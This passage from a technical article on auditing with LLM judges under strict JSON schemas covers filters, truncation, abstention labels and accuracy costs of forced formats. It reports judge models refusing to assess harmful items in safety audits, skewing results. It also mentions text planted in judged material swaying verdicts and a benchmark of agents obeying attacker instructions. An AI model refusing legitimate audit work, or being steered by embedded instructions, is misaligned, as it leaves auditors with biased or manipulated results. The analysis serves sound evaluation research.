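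**Content filters.** A filter is separate software that can block a request or cut off a reply, whatever the model would have done. According to OpenAI's instructions for JSON mode, a finish reason of `content_filter` means that a filter intervened and the JSON may be incomplete. Filters can also block the input before the judge writes anything. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their study because filters blocked inputs that seemed to contain illegal or harmful material.

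A reply that reaches the token limit is cut off. OpenAI's older interface then gives the finish reason `length`, and its newer one marks the response `incomplete`. Anthropic gives the stop reason `max_tokens` and advises retrying with a higher limit. The schema does little to stop a long explanation from using up the tokens before the verdict, because Anthropic does not support a maximum string length and OpenAI's list of supported string keywords does not include one.

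Stop sequences can also cut off the end of a JSON object. These are pieces of text, set by the API caller, that end the reply as soon as the model writes them. If one appears inside the JSON, OpenAI reports the same finish reason as for a complete answer. A judge with a schema doesn't need stop sequences, so an audit script should leave them out.

**Capitalization.** Anthropic does not guarantee that a value from an `enum` list will keep its capitalization. In the company's example, the schema allows "Conversation topic 3" and the model returns "Conversation Topic 3". An exact mask would have blocked the capital T, so the grammar is presumably looser than the schema here. The change usually affects the first letter after a space, so a label such as *Not enough information* is more likely to be altered than *supported*, *unsupported* or *unclear*, which carry little risk. The response finishes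 normally, with no error, and a script that counts exact matches would silently drop the altered labels. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding labels that differ only in case.

For Anthropic's API, a simplified routine for sorting replies could look like this:

```python
def sort_reply(reply):
    if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
        return "refused"
    if reply.stop_reason == "max_tokens":
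        return "truncated"
    try:
        data = json.loads(reply.text)
        data["verdict"] = data["verdict"].lower()
        validate(data, schema)
    except Exception:
        return "invalid"
    if not 0 <= data["confidence"] <= 100:
        return "out of range"
    return "valid"
```

Returning five different answers lets the auditor count them separately. "Refused" and "truncated" need different remedies, and a single total for "errors" would hide which problem the audit has. Google similarly says that its own models' output will be syntactically correct JSON, but that the application should always validate the values.

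### Anthropic's citations and strict output

A request that combines a JSON schema with Anthropic's citations feature returns an error. The feature lets Claude cite passages from the documents it receives, which would be useful in an audit where every verdict should rest on evidence. But it inserts citation blocks between stretches of ordinary text, which a strict schema does not allow.

The auditor has to choose between the schema and the provider's citations. With the schema, the evidence goes into an ordinary string field such as `evidence_quote`, which can hold an invented quotation. The auditor's code can search the passage for the quote, which catches inventions but also rejects a genuine quote with a changed comma. Alternatively, the judge can answer in prose with citations, and a second call can turn that answer into fields. This keeps the provider's links to the documents but doubles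 the number of calls, and the second call might convert the answer incorrectly.

### How much of JSON Schema the open engines handle

Auditors who run an open model on their own hardware choose their own decoding engine, and engines differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (January 2025) measured this with JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 9,558 schemas from real use, including function definitions, configuration files and thousands of schemas from GitHub.

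The benchmark separates three quantities:

- *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error or a crash.
- *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the model's output also turns out to be valid.
- The *compliance rate* is the second divided by the first. It estimates how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

Sampling cannot establish that the engine permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits, because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs.

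For each schema, a small Llama model with one billion parameters received a short instruction and two examples, then produced one output at temperature 0. A standard validator checked the result. An engine had 40 seconds to compile the schema and 40 more to generate, and running over counted as a failure. These are some of the empirical coverage figures, in per cent:

| Schemas | No strict decoding | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines |
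|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function definitions | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 |

On the GitHub schemas, Outlines did worse than no engine, mainly because of timeouts. It could take 40 seconds to ten minutes to handle lists and `enum` values, which it nominally supports.

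The commercial services followed a different strategy. OpenAI accepted only 13 per cent of the schemas with 30 to 100 fields, but the output was valid for 92 per cent of those. It accepted 9 per cent of the largest group in the table, and every output was valid. (The services ran their own models, so their coverage isn't directly comparable with that of the open engines.)

OpenAI's caution is useful in an audit because a rejected schema takes an afternoon to rewrite, whereas an engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it can let bad records into the results. The benchmark also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of test. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only three categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and was too permissive in one. Developers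 have reworked these engines since January 2025, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. Running an ordinary validator over every output takes almost no time and guards against schema violations in any version.

These limits matter little for a four-field schema. The benchmark left out GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields because they were too easy. The limits start to matter when an auditor wants a rule that links one field to another, such as requiring a non-empty `evidence_quote` whenever the verdict is *supported*. JSON Schema can express this rule with the keywords `if` and `then`, but none of the three providers lists them as supported.

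### Validating afterwards and trying again

Such rules are easy to check once the reply is complete. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, argues that checking afterwards may be the better approach in general. In its method, the model writes a reply, a validator checks it, and any failures go back to the model as feedback. On 9,558 real-world schemas, the same number as in JSONSchemaBench, this method covered 95 per cent, while popular strict-decoding engines covered as little as 50 per cent. It typically added one to three seconds per schema.

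The paper attributes part of the gap to a theoretical limit: the engines rely on context-free grammars, which cannot express some JSON Schema rules. For example, a schema can require every item in a list to be unique, so whether the next item is allowed depends on all the items before it. Other causes are practical, such as tokens that span a boundary in the grammar and state tables that grow too large.

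However, the 95 and the 50 measure somewhat different abilities. A model that gets feedback can try again, while the JSONSchemaBench runs gave a very small model only one attempt. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* acknowledges that models may be unusually good at JSON because they saw so much of it in training. Feedback might help less with a rarer format.

Telling a judge why its reply was invalid can also change its verdict, which matters in an audit. Rejecting an invalid reply and retrying with the same prompt leaves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged, but feedback changes the prompt, so that guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a judge returns *supported* with an empty quote, and the script replies that a *supported* verdict needs a quote. The judge can look for a real quote, make one up, or switch to *unclear*, and all three would pass the validator. Feedback about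 a missing bracket is harmless by comparison. A script that sends feedback about a field's content should store both the first and last replies, so that the auditor can count how many verdicts changed.

An auditor can use strict decoding to enforce the fields and labels, and a validator to check any constraints the provider's grammar leaves out.

### When the missing verdicts are not a random sample

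An audit of 10,000 items can lose 200 verdicts with little harm if they are missing at random. Formatting errors such as code fences and missing brackets may be close to random, because they have little to do with whether an item breaks the rules. Refusals and blocked inputs depend directly on an item's content, and in a safety audit the items most likely to trigger them are the ones the audit is meant to find. Strict decoding fixes the formatting errors but not the refusals or blocked inputs, so an audit can end up with fewer missing verdicts but a larger share of them from the items it is meant to find.

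Biskupski and Kleber found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the Gemini models and especially Llama 3.3 70B sometimes declined to judge items with undesirable content, such as those in the category for harmful behaviour. Refusals were most common with the shortest of the three prompts. The earlier format test could not have revealed this, because they had chosen inoffensive items to avoid refusals. Any test of a judge's formatting that uses only harmless examples can likewise miss refusals that occur when the judge is run on dangerous ones.

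Biskupski and Kleber describe the refusals as occasional, count them as format errors, and report that most of the models handled harmful content reliably. They still advise against using a judge that refuses, or an API with a strong content filter, for harmful topics. The models they tested are several generations old, so today's may refuse more or less often.

Truncation could have a similar effect, since a difficult item tends to need a longer explanation. The jailbreak items on which the smaller judges lost their formatting were the only ones in that study with two question-and-answer pairs each. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that complexity was part of the problem.

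An invented example shows how far this can distort a result. An auditor compares two AI systems on 1,000 transcripts each. System A produced 100 harmful replies and system B produced 60. System A's harmful replies were more extreme, and the judge refused to assess 60 of them. It assessed all the other transcripts from both systems correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 100 | 60 |
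| Refused by the judge | 60 | 0 |
| Harmful verdicts returned | 40 | 60 |
| All verdicts returned | 940 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of returned verdicts | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| True harmful share | 10.0% | 6.0% |

System A looks safer because the judge failed to return valid output for its worst output. Requiring a minimum rate of valid output would not reveal this problem, since System A's 94 per cent rate would pass the 90 per cent cut-off that Biskupski and Kleber used to select models.

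Leaving out outputs that cannot be parsed, as in the table, is the easiest way to calculate a score, but it can be badly misleading. Berriche and colleagues report an extreme case, though for a model under test and not a judge. On one task about software vulnerabilities, Gemma 4 scored 100 per cent when the scoring script ignored answers it could not parse. When all the questions were counted, it scored 0.2 per cent, because it had given a readable answer to only about one in 500.

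Another option is to count each gap as a failure. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether conversations comply with a required procedure, treats invalid JSON as an empty answer and scores it zero. That makes sense for measuring how well the judge works, because a judge that returns nothing usable has failed. It makes less sense for measuring how the audited system behaved, because someone would have to guess whether to count a judge's refusal as "harmful" or "harmless".

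Auditors can avoid guessing how to count invalid outputs by calculating the result under opposite assumptions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents obey instructions planted by an attacker. Between 38.7 and 100 per cent of outputs were valid, depending on the model. The researchers reported robustness among the valid outputs, then recalculated it with every invalid output counted as safe, and again with every one counted as a successful attack. The width of the resulting range shows how much the invalid outputs could change the result. For another benchmark, in which the models judge recorded agent behaviour, they excluded one model because 21 per cent of its output was unparseable.

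In the invented example, system A's harmful share is between 4 per cent, if all 60 refused transcripts were harmless, and 10 per cent, if all were harmful. System B's is 6 per cent either way, so the audit can't yet rank the two systems. A different judge might accept the 60 transcripts, but its verdicts may not be comparable with the first judge's unless both have assessed some of the same items. Sixty transcripts are few enough for a person to read, which would settle the ranking.

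## What does a valid output say about whether the judgement is correct?

If the claim-checking judge returns a valid output, an auditor knows that it has exactly the four listed fields, that the quote and explanation are text, that the verdict is one of three labels, and that the confidence is a whole number. The auditor doesn't know whether the quote comes from the passage, whether the explanation supports the verdict, whether the confidence means anything, or whether the verdict is true.

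### A wrong output that fits the schema

Suppose that in the nurses example, where the claim says "most" and the passage says 46 per cent, the judge returns this:

```json
{
  "evidence_quote": "Most nurses had worked a night shift in the past month",
  "explanation": "The passage says directly that most nurses had worked night shifts.",
  "verdict": "supported",
  "confidence": 97
}
```

The quoted sentence does not appear in the passage, the explanation relies on that invented quote, and the verdict is wrong. The output is still valid, and adding more schema keywords wouldn't make it invalid. A range for `confidence` would allow 97. A text pattern could require a quote of at least five words, but this one has eleven. The output would also satisfy a rule that a *supported* verdict needs a non-empty quote.

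A validator receives the schema and the output but not the passage. If a passage about another survey reported that most nurses worked a night shift that month, the same output would be correct. A fixed schema that rejected the output for the first passage would also reject it for the second.

An auditor can prevent invented quotations by writing a new schema for each claim that permits only sentences from the relevant passage as values of `evidence_quote`, though the system then has to compile a grammar for each item. The judge could still quote the real sentence about 46 per cent and wrongly call the claim *supported*. To prevent that too, the schema would have to permit only the correct verdict, which the auditor would need to know before running the judge.

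*EviBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer questions about products when evidence is missing or conflicting, directly measures errors in valid outputs. Its hallucination rate is the share of valid outputs in which the model answered when it should have abstained, cited a source it had not received, or gave a wrong value. The rate excludes invalid outputs, so it should be reported with the percentage of outputs that were valid. A citation of an available but irrelevant source can go uncounted. The equivalent in claim checking would be a genuine quotation unrelated to the claim.

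A judge's verdict can also conflict with its explanation. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override*, judges first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict while they had access to that list. On claims that the dataset labels CONFLICTING, GPT-5.6 Terra still answered SUPPORTS or REFUTES 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, this happened in 23 of 33 such cases.

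Confidence scores did not reliably separate correct verdicts from wrong ones in that study either. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease, so the dataset's label is CONFLICTING. A panel of three older judges answered REFUTES with a mean confidence of 0.96. Across 28 errors of this kind, the panel's confidence averaged 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on one-sided claims. No confidence cut-off in the tested range removed the errors without also removing correct verdicts.

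Text inside the judged material, such as a sentence addressed to the judge, can sway the verdict too while the output stays valid.

OpenAI warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and suggests clearer instructions, examples, or splitting the task into simpler parts. Google tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Google's advice is sound but hard to follow, because a wrong verdict has the same format as a right one. Refusals and truncated replies come with a signal that a script can detect.

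### A thousand valid outputs

Even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 claims, of which 40 are unsupported. All 1,000 outputs are valid, and the judge never answers *unclear*. It catches 90 per cent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 84 claims, 48 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged as unsupported | Not flagged | Total |
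|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsupported | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Really supported | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 flags are right:

```
share of flags that are right = (0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05)
                              = 0.036 / 0.084
                              ≈ 43%
```

The other 48 flags are wrong, though each includes a quote, an explanation and a confidence score. They outnumber the correct flags because supported claims are 24 times as common as unsupported ones, so even a small error rate on supported claims produces many wrong flags.

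Overall accuracy does not show this. The judge is right on 948 of 1,000 claims. A judge that always answered *supported* would be right on 960 and produce only valid outputs, but it would find none of the unsupported claims.

The 43 per cent also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If 400 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same judge with the same error rates would flag 390 and be right about 360 of them, or 92 per cent. A judge whose flags were mostly right on a test set with many unsupported claims can therefore be wrong much more often when it flags claims in an audit where few are unsupported.

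An auditor who counted the flags would also overstate the share of unsupported claims, reporting 8.4 per cent when the true figure is 4 per cent. Correcting the figure requires an estimate of the judge's error rates.

### When the judge has no basis for an answer

Suppose the script that downloads the cited pages fails on one of them and passes the judge a cookie notice instead. The judge has nothing to assess, but it must still supply a label and a number because `verdict` and `confidence` are required. Under the example's definitions, the label would probably be *unsupported*, which covers passages with nothing to back the claim. The audit would then record a bad citation instead of a failed download, even if the cited source was good.

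OpenAI warns that the model can invent content when the input is completely unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input doesn't fit. That would work for `evidence_quote` but not for `verdict`, where the mask allows only the three labels.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested what models do with fields that the input gives them no way to fill. It kept the inputs the same and varied only the output format, which was free prose, a JSON schema with an explicit value for "no answer", or a JSON schema with required fields and no such value. With a required sentiment field, a model made up a sentiment in 40 out of 40 trials. In the third format, all nine open models in the study and GPT-5.5 made up answers in 100 per cent of trials.

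The schema's design guarantees those 100 per cent figures. If a required field accepts only a closed list of labels and none of them means "cannot tell", any valid output contains an invented answer. A more useful finding is that, under a required-field schema, an instruction meant to prevent invented answers made no difference for four of the six models tested. A team whose prompt had prevented invented answers could start getting them after switching to JSON, with no sign of the change in the output.

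It is easy to write a required field without noticing that it has no value for missing evidence. An example in Google's guide has a required `sentiment` field that must be *positive*, *neutral* or *negative*. The field works for the sample input, which is an enthusiastic comment about a user interface. A blank comment would also have to get one of the three values, most likely *neutral*, and would then be indistinguishable from a lukewarm comment.

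Some benchmarks have prompts that require models to fill in fields even when they can't extract the value. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract structured information from images, instructs the model to use the schema's default if there is one. Otherwise, the model should put a hash character in a text field and the first listed value in an `enum` field. It may use `null` only where the schema allows it. A hash is easy to spot, but the first value of an `enum` looks like any other answer. In the claim-checking schema, the first value is *supported*, so a judge that followed this rule would approve every claim it couldn't assess.

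*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes a field that is absent from one that is explicitly `null`. It counts leaving out a value that the document contains as an omission, and giving a value when the correct answer is `null` as a hallucination. A schema that requires every field makes omissions impossible. But unless the schema also permits an empty answer, a model that would have left a field out has to invent a value, and false information is usually harder to find than a gap.

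### Three ways to let a judge abstain

An auditor can build abstention into the schema in several ways. For the claim check, the main ones look like this:

```
# 1. A null verdict
"verdict": { "type": ["string", "null"],
             "enum": ["supported", "unsupported", null] }

# 2. A label for doubt
"verdict": { "type": "string",
             "enum": ["supported", "unsupported", "unclear"] }

# 3. A separate field
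"enough_evidence": { "type": "boolean" },
"verdict": { "type": "string",
             "enum": ["supported", "unsupported"] }
```

All three large providers accept `null`. A value has to satisfy both `type` and `enum`, so `null` must appear in both. OpenAI's example of an optional temperature unit permits `null` as a type but lists only "F" and "C" in the `enum`, so a validator that follows the standard would reject `null` there. A bigger problem is that `null` has no set meaning. It could mean that the passage was missing or ambiguous, or that the judge found the question too hard.

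The auditor can define a label such as *unclear* in the prompt and count it like any other verdict. But that label can cover cases that need different responses. For example, a passage that failed to load needs to be downloaded again, while a passage that a careful reader could interpret either way needs human review. If both cases are common, the audit should have a label for each.

With a separate `enough_evidence` field, the judge reports whether the evidence is sufficient as well as giving a verdict on the claim. The auditor can then see which way the judge leans even when the evidence is thin. But the schema still requires a verdict after `enough_evidence` is false, and a script that reads only `verdict` will count it as a real one. Removing *unclear* from the list of verdicts also brings back the problem where a judge that starts to write "unclear" ends up with *unsupported*, because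 the two words share their first letters. The safest rule is to discard the verdict whenever `enough_evidence` is false.

The schema can enforce that rule with `anyOf`, a keyword that lets a field hold one of several kinds of object. Google's guide uses it for a spam filter, which returns one set of fields for spam and another for everything else. A claim-checking judge could likewise return either a quote with a verdict or only a note of what is missing, without a verdict that someone could misread. OpenAI also supports `anyOf`, but not at the top level of the schema, so the alternatives have to go inside a field.

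### What a forced choice hides

An abstention option can be useful even when the judge has all the information it needs, because sometimes the standard itself allows two answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater can name every option that could reasonably apply.

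In an example close to one from Guerdan and colleagues, 50 per cent of raters consider only "no" reasonable, 20 per cent only "yes", and 30 per cent both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the result is 65 per cent "no" and 35 per cent "yes". The result would be the same if 65 per cent of raters considered only "no" reasonable and 35 per cent only "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can infer from forced choices which answers raters consider reasonable unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit.

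This matters more because raters resolve such cases differently. The researchers tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge rated each item ten times in each format. The researchers then estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option in a forced choice would include the positive one in a response set. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges.

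Evaluating judges against people's forced choices can lead an auditor to choose the wrong judge. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30 per cent less consistent with the human decisions. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports a largest gap of 31 per cent.

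One weakness of these comparisons is that Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. The gaps depend on those assumptions, and all the judges are old by now, but the proof doesn't depend on the assumptions or the judges.

Their first recommendation is to add a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In the claim-checking schema, *unclear* already serves this purpose. If an auditor can't define such an option, they recommend collecting response sets. Rating about 100 items in both formats was enough to recover most of the benefit.

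### Judges that ignore the option

Adding a label doesn't mean that judges will use it when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* tested this on 285 fact-checking claims, each supplied with evidence gathered by human annotators. When its panel of three older judges could choose only SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT_ENOUGH_INFO, it chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES for 88.7 per cent of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, so a label for missing evidence is a poor substitute for one that covers conflicting evidence. With CONFLICTING added, the panel still chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES for 18.7 per cent of those claims.

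Four newer judges then received all four labels. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each judge answered SUPPORTS or REFUTES although the dataset's label was neither. The detailed prompt explained when to use CONFLICTING and gave three worked examples. The neutral prompt only listed the labels with a short explanation of each.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Not enough evidence, detailed prompt | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt |
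|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 9 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 20 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 29 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21 | 20 | 59 |

The wording of the prompt made more difference than the choice of judge. An auditor who adds *unclear* to the schema without defining it should expect results closer to those in the last column. All four judges gave fewer false CONFLICTING verdicts with the detailed prompt than with the neutral one, so the detailed prompt's gains didn't come from judges calling everything conflicting.

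The percentages depend on the dataset's labels, which are not very reliable. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should count as conflicting, and the other thought two different ones should. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because it uses the same labels for both.

Some judges could identify the conflict when asked about it separately. In a fresh conversation that did not mention verdicts, each judge had to say whether the evidence pointed both ways and quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. The other two judges often missed conflicts that they had themselves labelled CONFLICTING, so the test provides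 little evidence about them. These results are the best evidence for a separate field like `enough_evidence`, although asking the question in its own conversation may work better than adding a field to the same object.

### Judges that overuse it

Other models abstain too readily. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on one of the two datasets fell from 61.9 to 23.2 per cent.

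When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often, and one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect.

When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, the models got about 66 per cent of the questions they had answered "Unknown" right. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered most of them. That seems too strong, because guessing between true and false already gets 50 per cent. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 66 per cent means that it knew about a third, so perhaps two abstentions in three were reasonable. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the right answer, and larger models overused it less.

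Adding a fourth label also lowered the accuracy of the panel of older fact-checking judges on 100 claims with one-sided evidence, from 95 to 78 per cent. A stricter rule, under which a single vote for CONFLICTING decided the panel's verdict, nearly halved the unwarranted verdicts on conflicting claims but lowered accuracy on the one-sided claims to 67 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence before its verdict, it took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. For gpt-oss-120b, the same procedure removed 14 unwarranted verdicts without adding any false conflicts.

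It isn't settled why some judges underuse the option and others overuse it. The tasks differ a lot, and a logic problem gets harder with every step, whereas reading two pieces of evidence doesn't. An audit therefore needs to measure both underuse and overuse on its own material, with some test items that deserve a firm verdict and some that don't.

Overusing an *unclear* label gives people more to read, but the label can still be worth having. Suppose the judge in the 1,000-claim example uses it for 100 claims: 6 of its 36 correct flags, 24 of its 48 false flags and 70 claims that it had passed. That leaves 54 flags, of which 30 (56 per cent) are right, compared with 43 per cent before. Somebody then has to read the 100 unclear claims. If nobody does and the auditor counts them as supported, the audit catches 30 of the 40 bad claims instead of 36. If the auditor counts them as unsupported,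 there are 154 flags and at most 40 of them can be right. Auditors should decide how to treat *unclear* before they see the verdicts, so that they can't pick the rule that gives the result they prefer.

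## Does forcing a format make the model less accurate?

When an auditor moves a judge from prose to strict JSON, the prompt starts asking for named fields and the decoder starts blocking any token that would break the schema. Either change could affect the verdict. To separate their effects, the auditor needs to run the judge on the same items three times, once in free prose, once with a prompt that asks for JSON, and once with the decoder also enforcing the schema. Most early studies didn't do this, which explains a good part of the dispute over whether forcing a format lowers accuracy.

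Asking for JSON can lower small open models' accuracy on hard reasoning problems by several percentage points. Masking tokens that would break the format usually lowers accuracy less than asking does, and recent commercial models often lose no accuracy with a short schema. But nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, puzzles and tool calls, and very little from judges.

### The 2024 dispute

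The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, August 2024), which tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Asking for JSON with named fields instead of plain text lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 49 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 75 to 49 for Llama 3 8B, and from 87 to 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89.

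Those losses came from the prompt alone, without a mask. Some were probably parsing failures rather than reasoning failures. On GSM8K, about 60 per cent of Claude's JSON replies and 23 per cent of Llama's failed to parse, and each figure is close to the size of that model's loss. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies parsed, so its drop needs another explanation.

Tam and colleagues tested constrained output with JSON mode, which doesn't fix the fields or their order. On the last-letter task, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without working anything out first. But JSON mode improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy a lot when it had to choose among 49 medical diagnoses, and was competitive on three other classification tasks.

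They later tried GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's strict schemas. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Swapped objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Strict decoding was more accurate than asking the model for the format on all three tasks, although on the last two the difference was smaller than the variation between prompts. Free text was the most accurate on two of the three tasks.

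Kurt replied later that year in *Say What You Mean*, on behalf of dottxt, which makes Outlines and sells structured generation. He objected mainly that the prompts weren't comparable. On the last-letter task, the JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. He wrote a fuller prompt with a worked example and ran Llama 3 8B again. With the format enforced, accuracy rose from 77 to 78 per cent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 on last letters and from 41 to 44 on swapped objects.

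He also showed that measured accuracy depended heavily on how answers were extracted from the replies. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract them. On one set of their stored replies, accuracy was 35 per cent with a strict text pattern, 57 per cent with Claude and 61 per cent with a looser set of patterns, even though the replies were the same each time.

Kurt was right about the prompts, but his numbers don't prove that enforcement helps. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so his four-point gain amounts to six answers. His schema also required each answer to be four capital letters, which ruled out some mistakes. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post that reviewed both sides, called the rebuttal very compelling and the original study badly flawed, but it didn't conclude that fixed formats are harmless.

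### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the three-way comparison on a large scale. They tested four commercial models and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

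For the open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

The averages hide a larger cost for JSON on maths. Averaging the published JSON results over the six open models gives these changes from free text, in percentage points:

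| Task | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | −6.6 | −11.0 |
| Graduate science | −6.9 | −7.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −1.8 | −3.4 |

So masking reduces accuracy only a little on science questions, but more on maths. These figures count a right answer as right even if the reply breaks the format. They therefore leave out a benefit of enforcement, which raised the share of replies a program could read from 56 to 92 per cent. If an audit script discards unreadable replies, the measured loss would be smaller, or there could even be a gain.

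Merely asking for JSON may hurt accuracy because a form with a reasoning field prompts the model to cut its working short. Lee and colleagues found that 71 per cent of formatted replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it.

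Enforcing JSON mostly didn't make the recent commercial models less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher with it than in free text on all three tasks. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.0 points on science but gained on the other two. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost 9.2 points on the puzzles. Four small commercial models are too few to show that the problem is solved, and the good results apply only to JSON. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholder text.

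### Very small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models small enough to run on a personal device. Three of them, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, were given short synthetic problems and a schema that allowed only the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

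The 19.7 per cent includes right answers in replies that broke the schema. If only right answers in usable replies count, accuracy falls from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent with enforcement. The difference between the two counts is clearest in arithmetic, where 32 per cent of the unenforced replies contained the right answer but only 3 per cent had it in a usable form. On the stricter count, Qwen2.5-1.5B still lost 12.6 points, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained from enforcement because it was so bad at writing JSON unaided.

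The most striking result came from a calendar task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into entries with fields such as date, start time and duration. All 200 entries were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 per cent without enforcement to 48.0 per cent with it.

Here, masking itself seems to have ruined the content of well-formed output. Few auditors would pick a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, but if masking can do this, it matters for larger models too.

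### Long forms and hard problems

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argued in June that the cost depends on how much a model has to spare. The paper's main test used 100 of the hardest problems in a standard maths collection. One prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another asked for a long JSON form covering the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A third asked for the same content in prose, which controls for the length of the instructions. Accuracy in per cent was:

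| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

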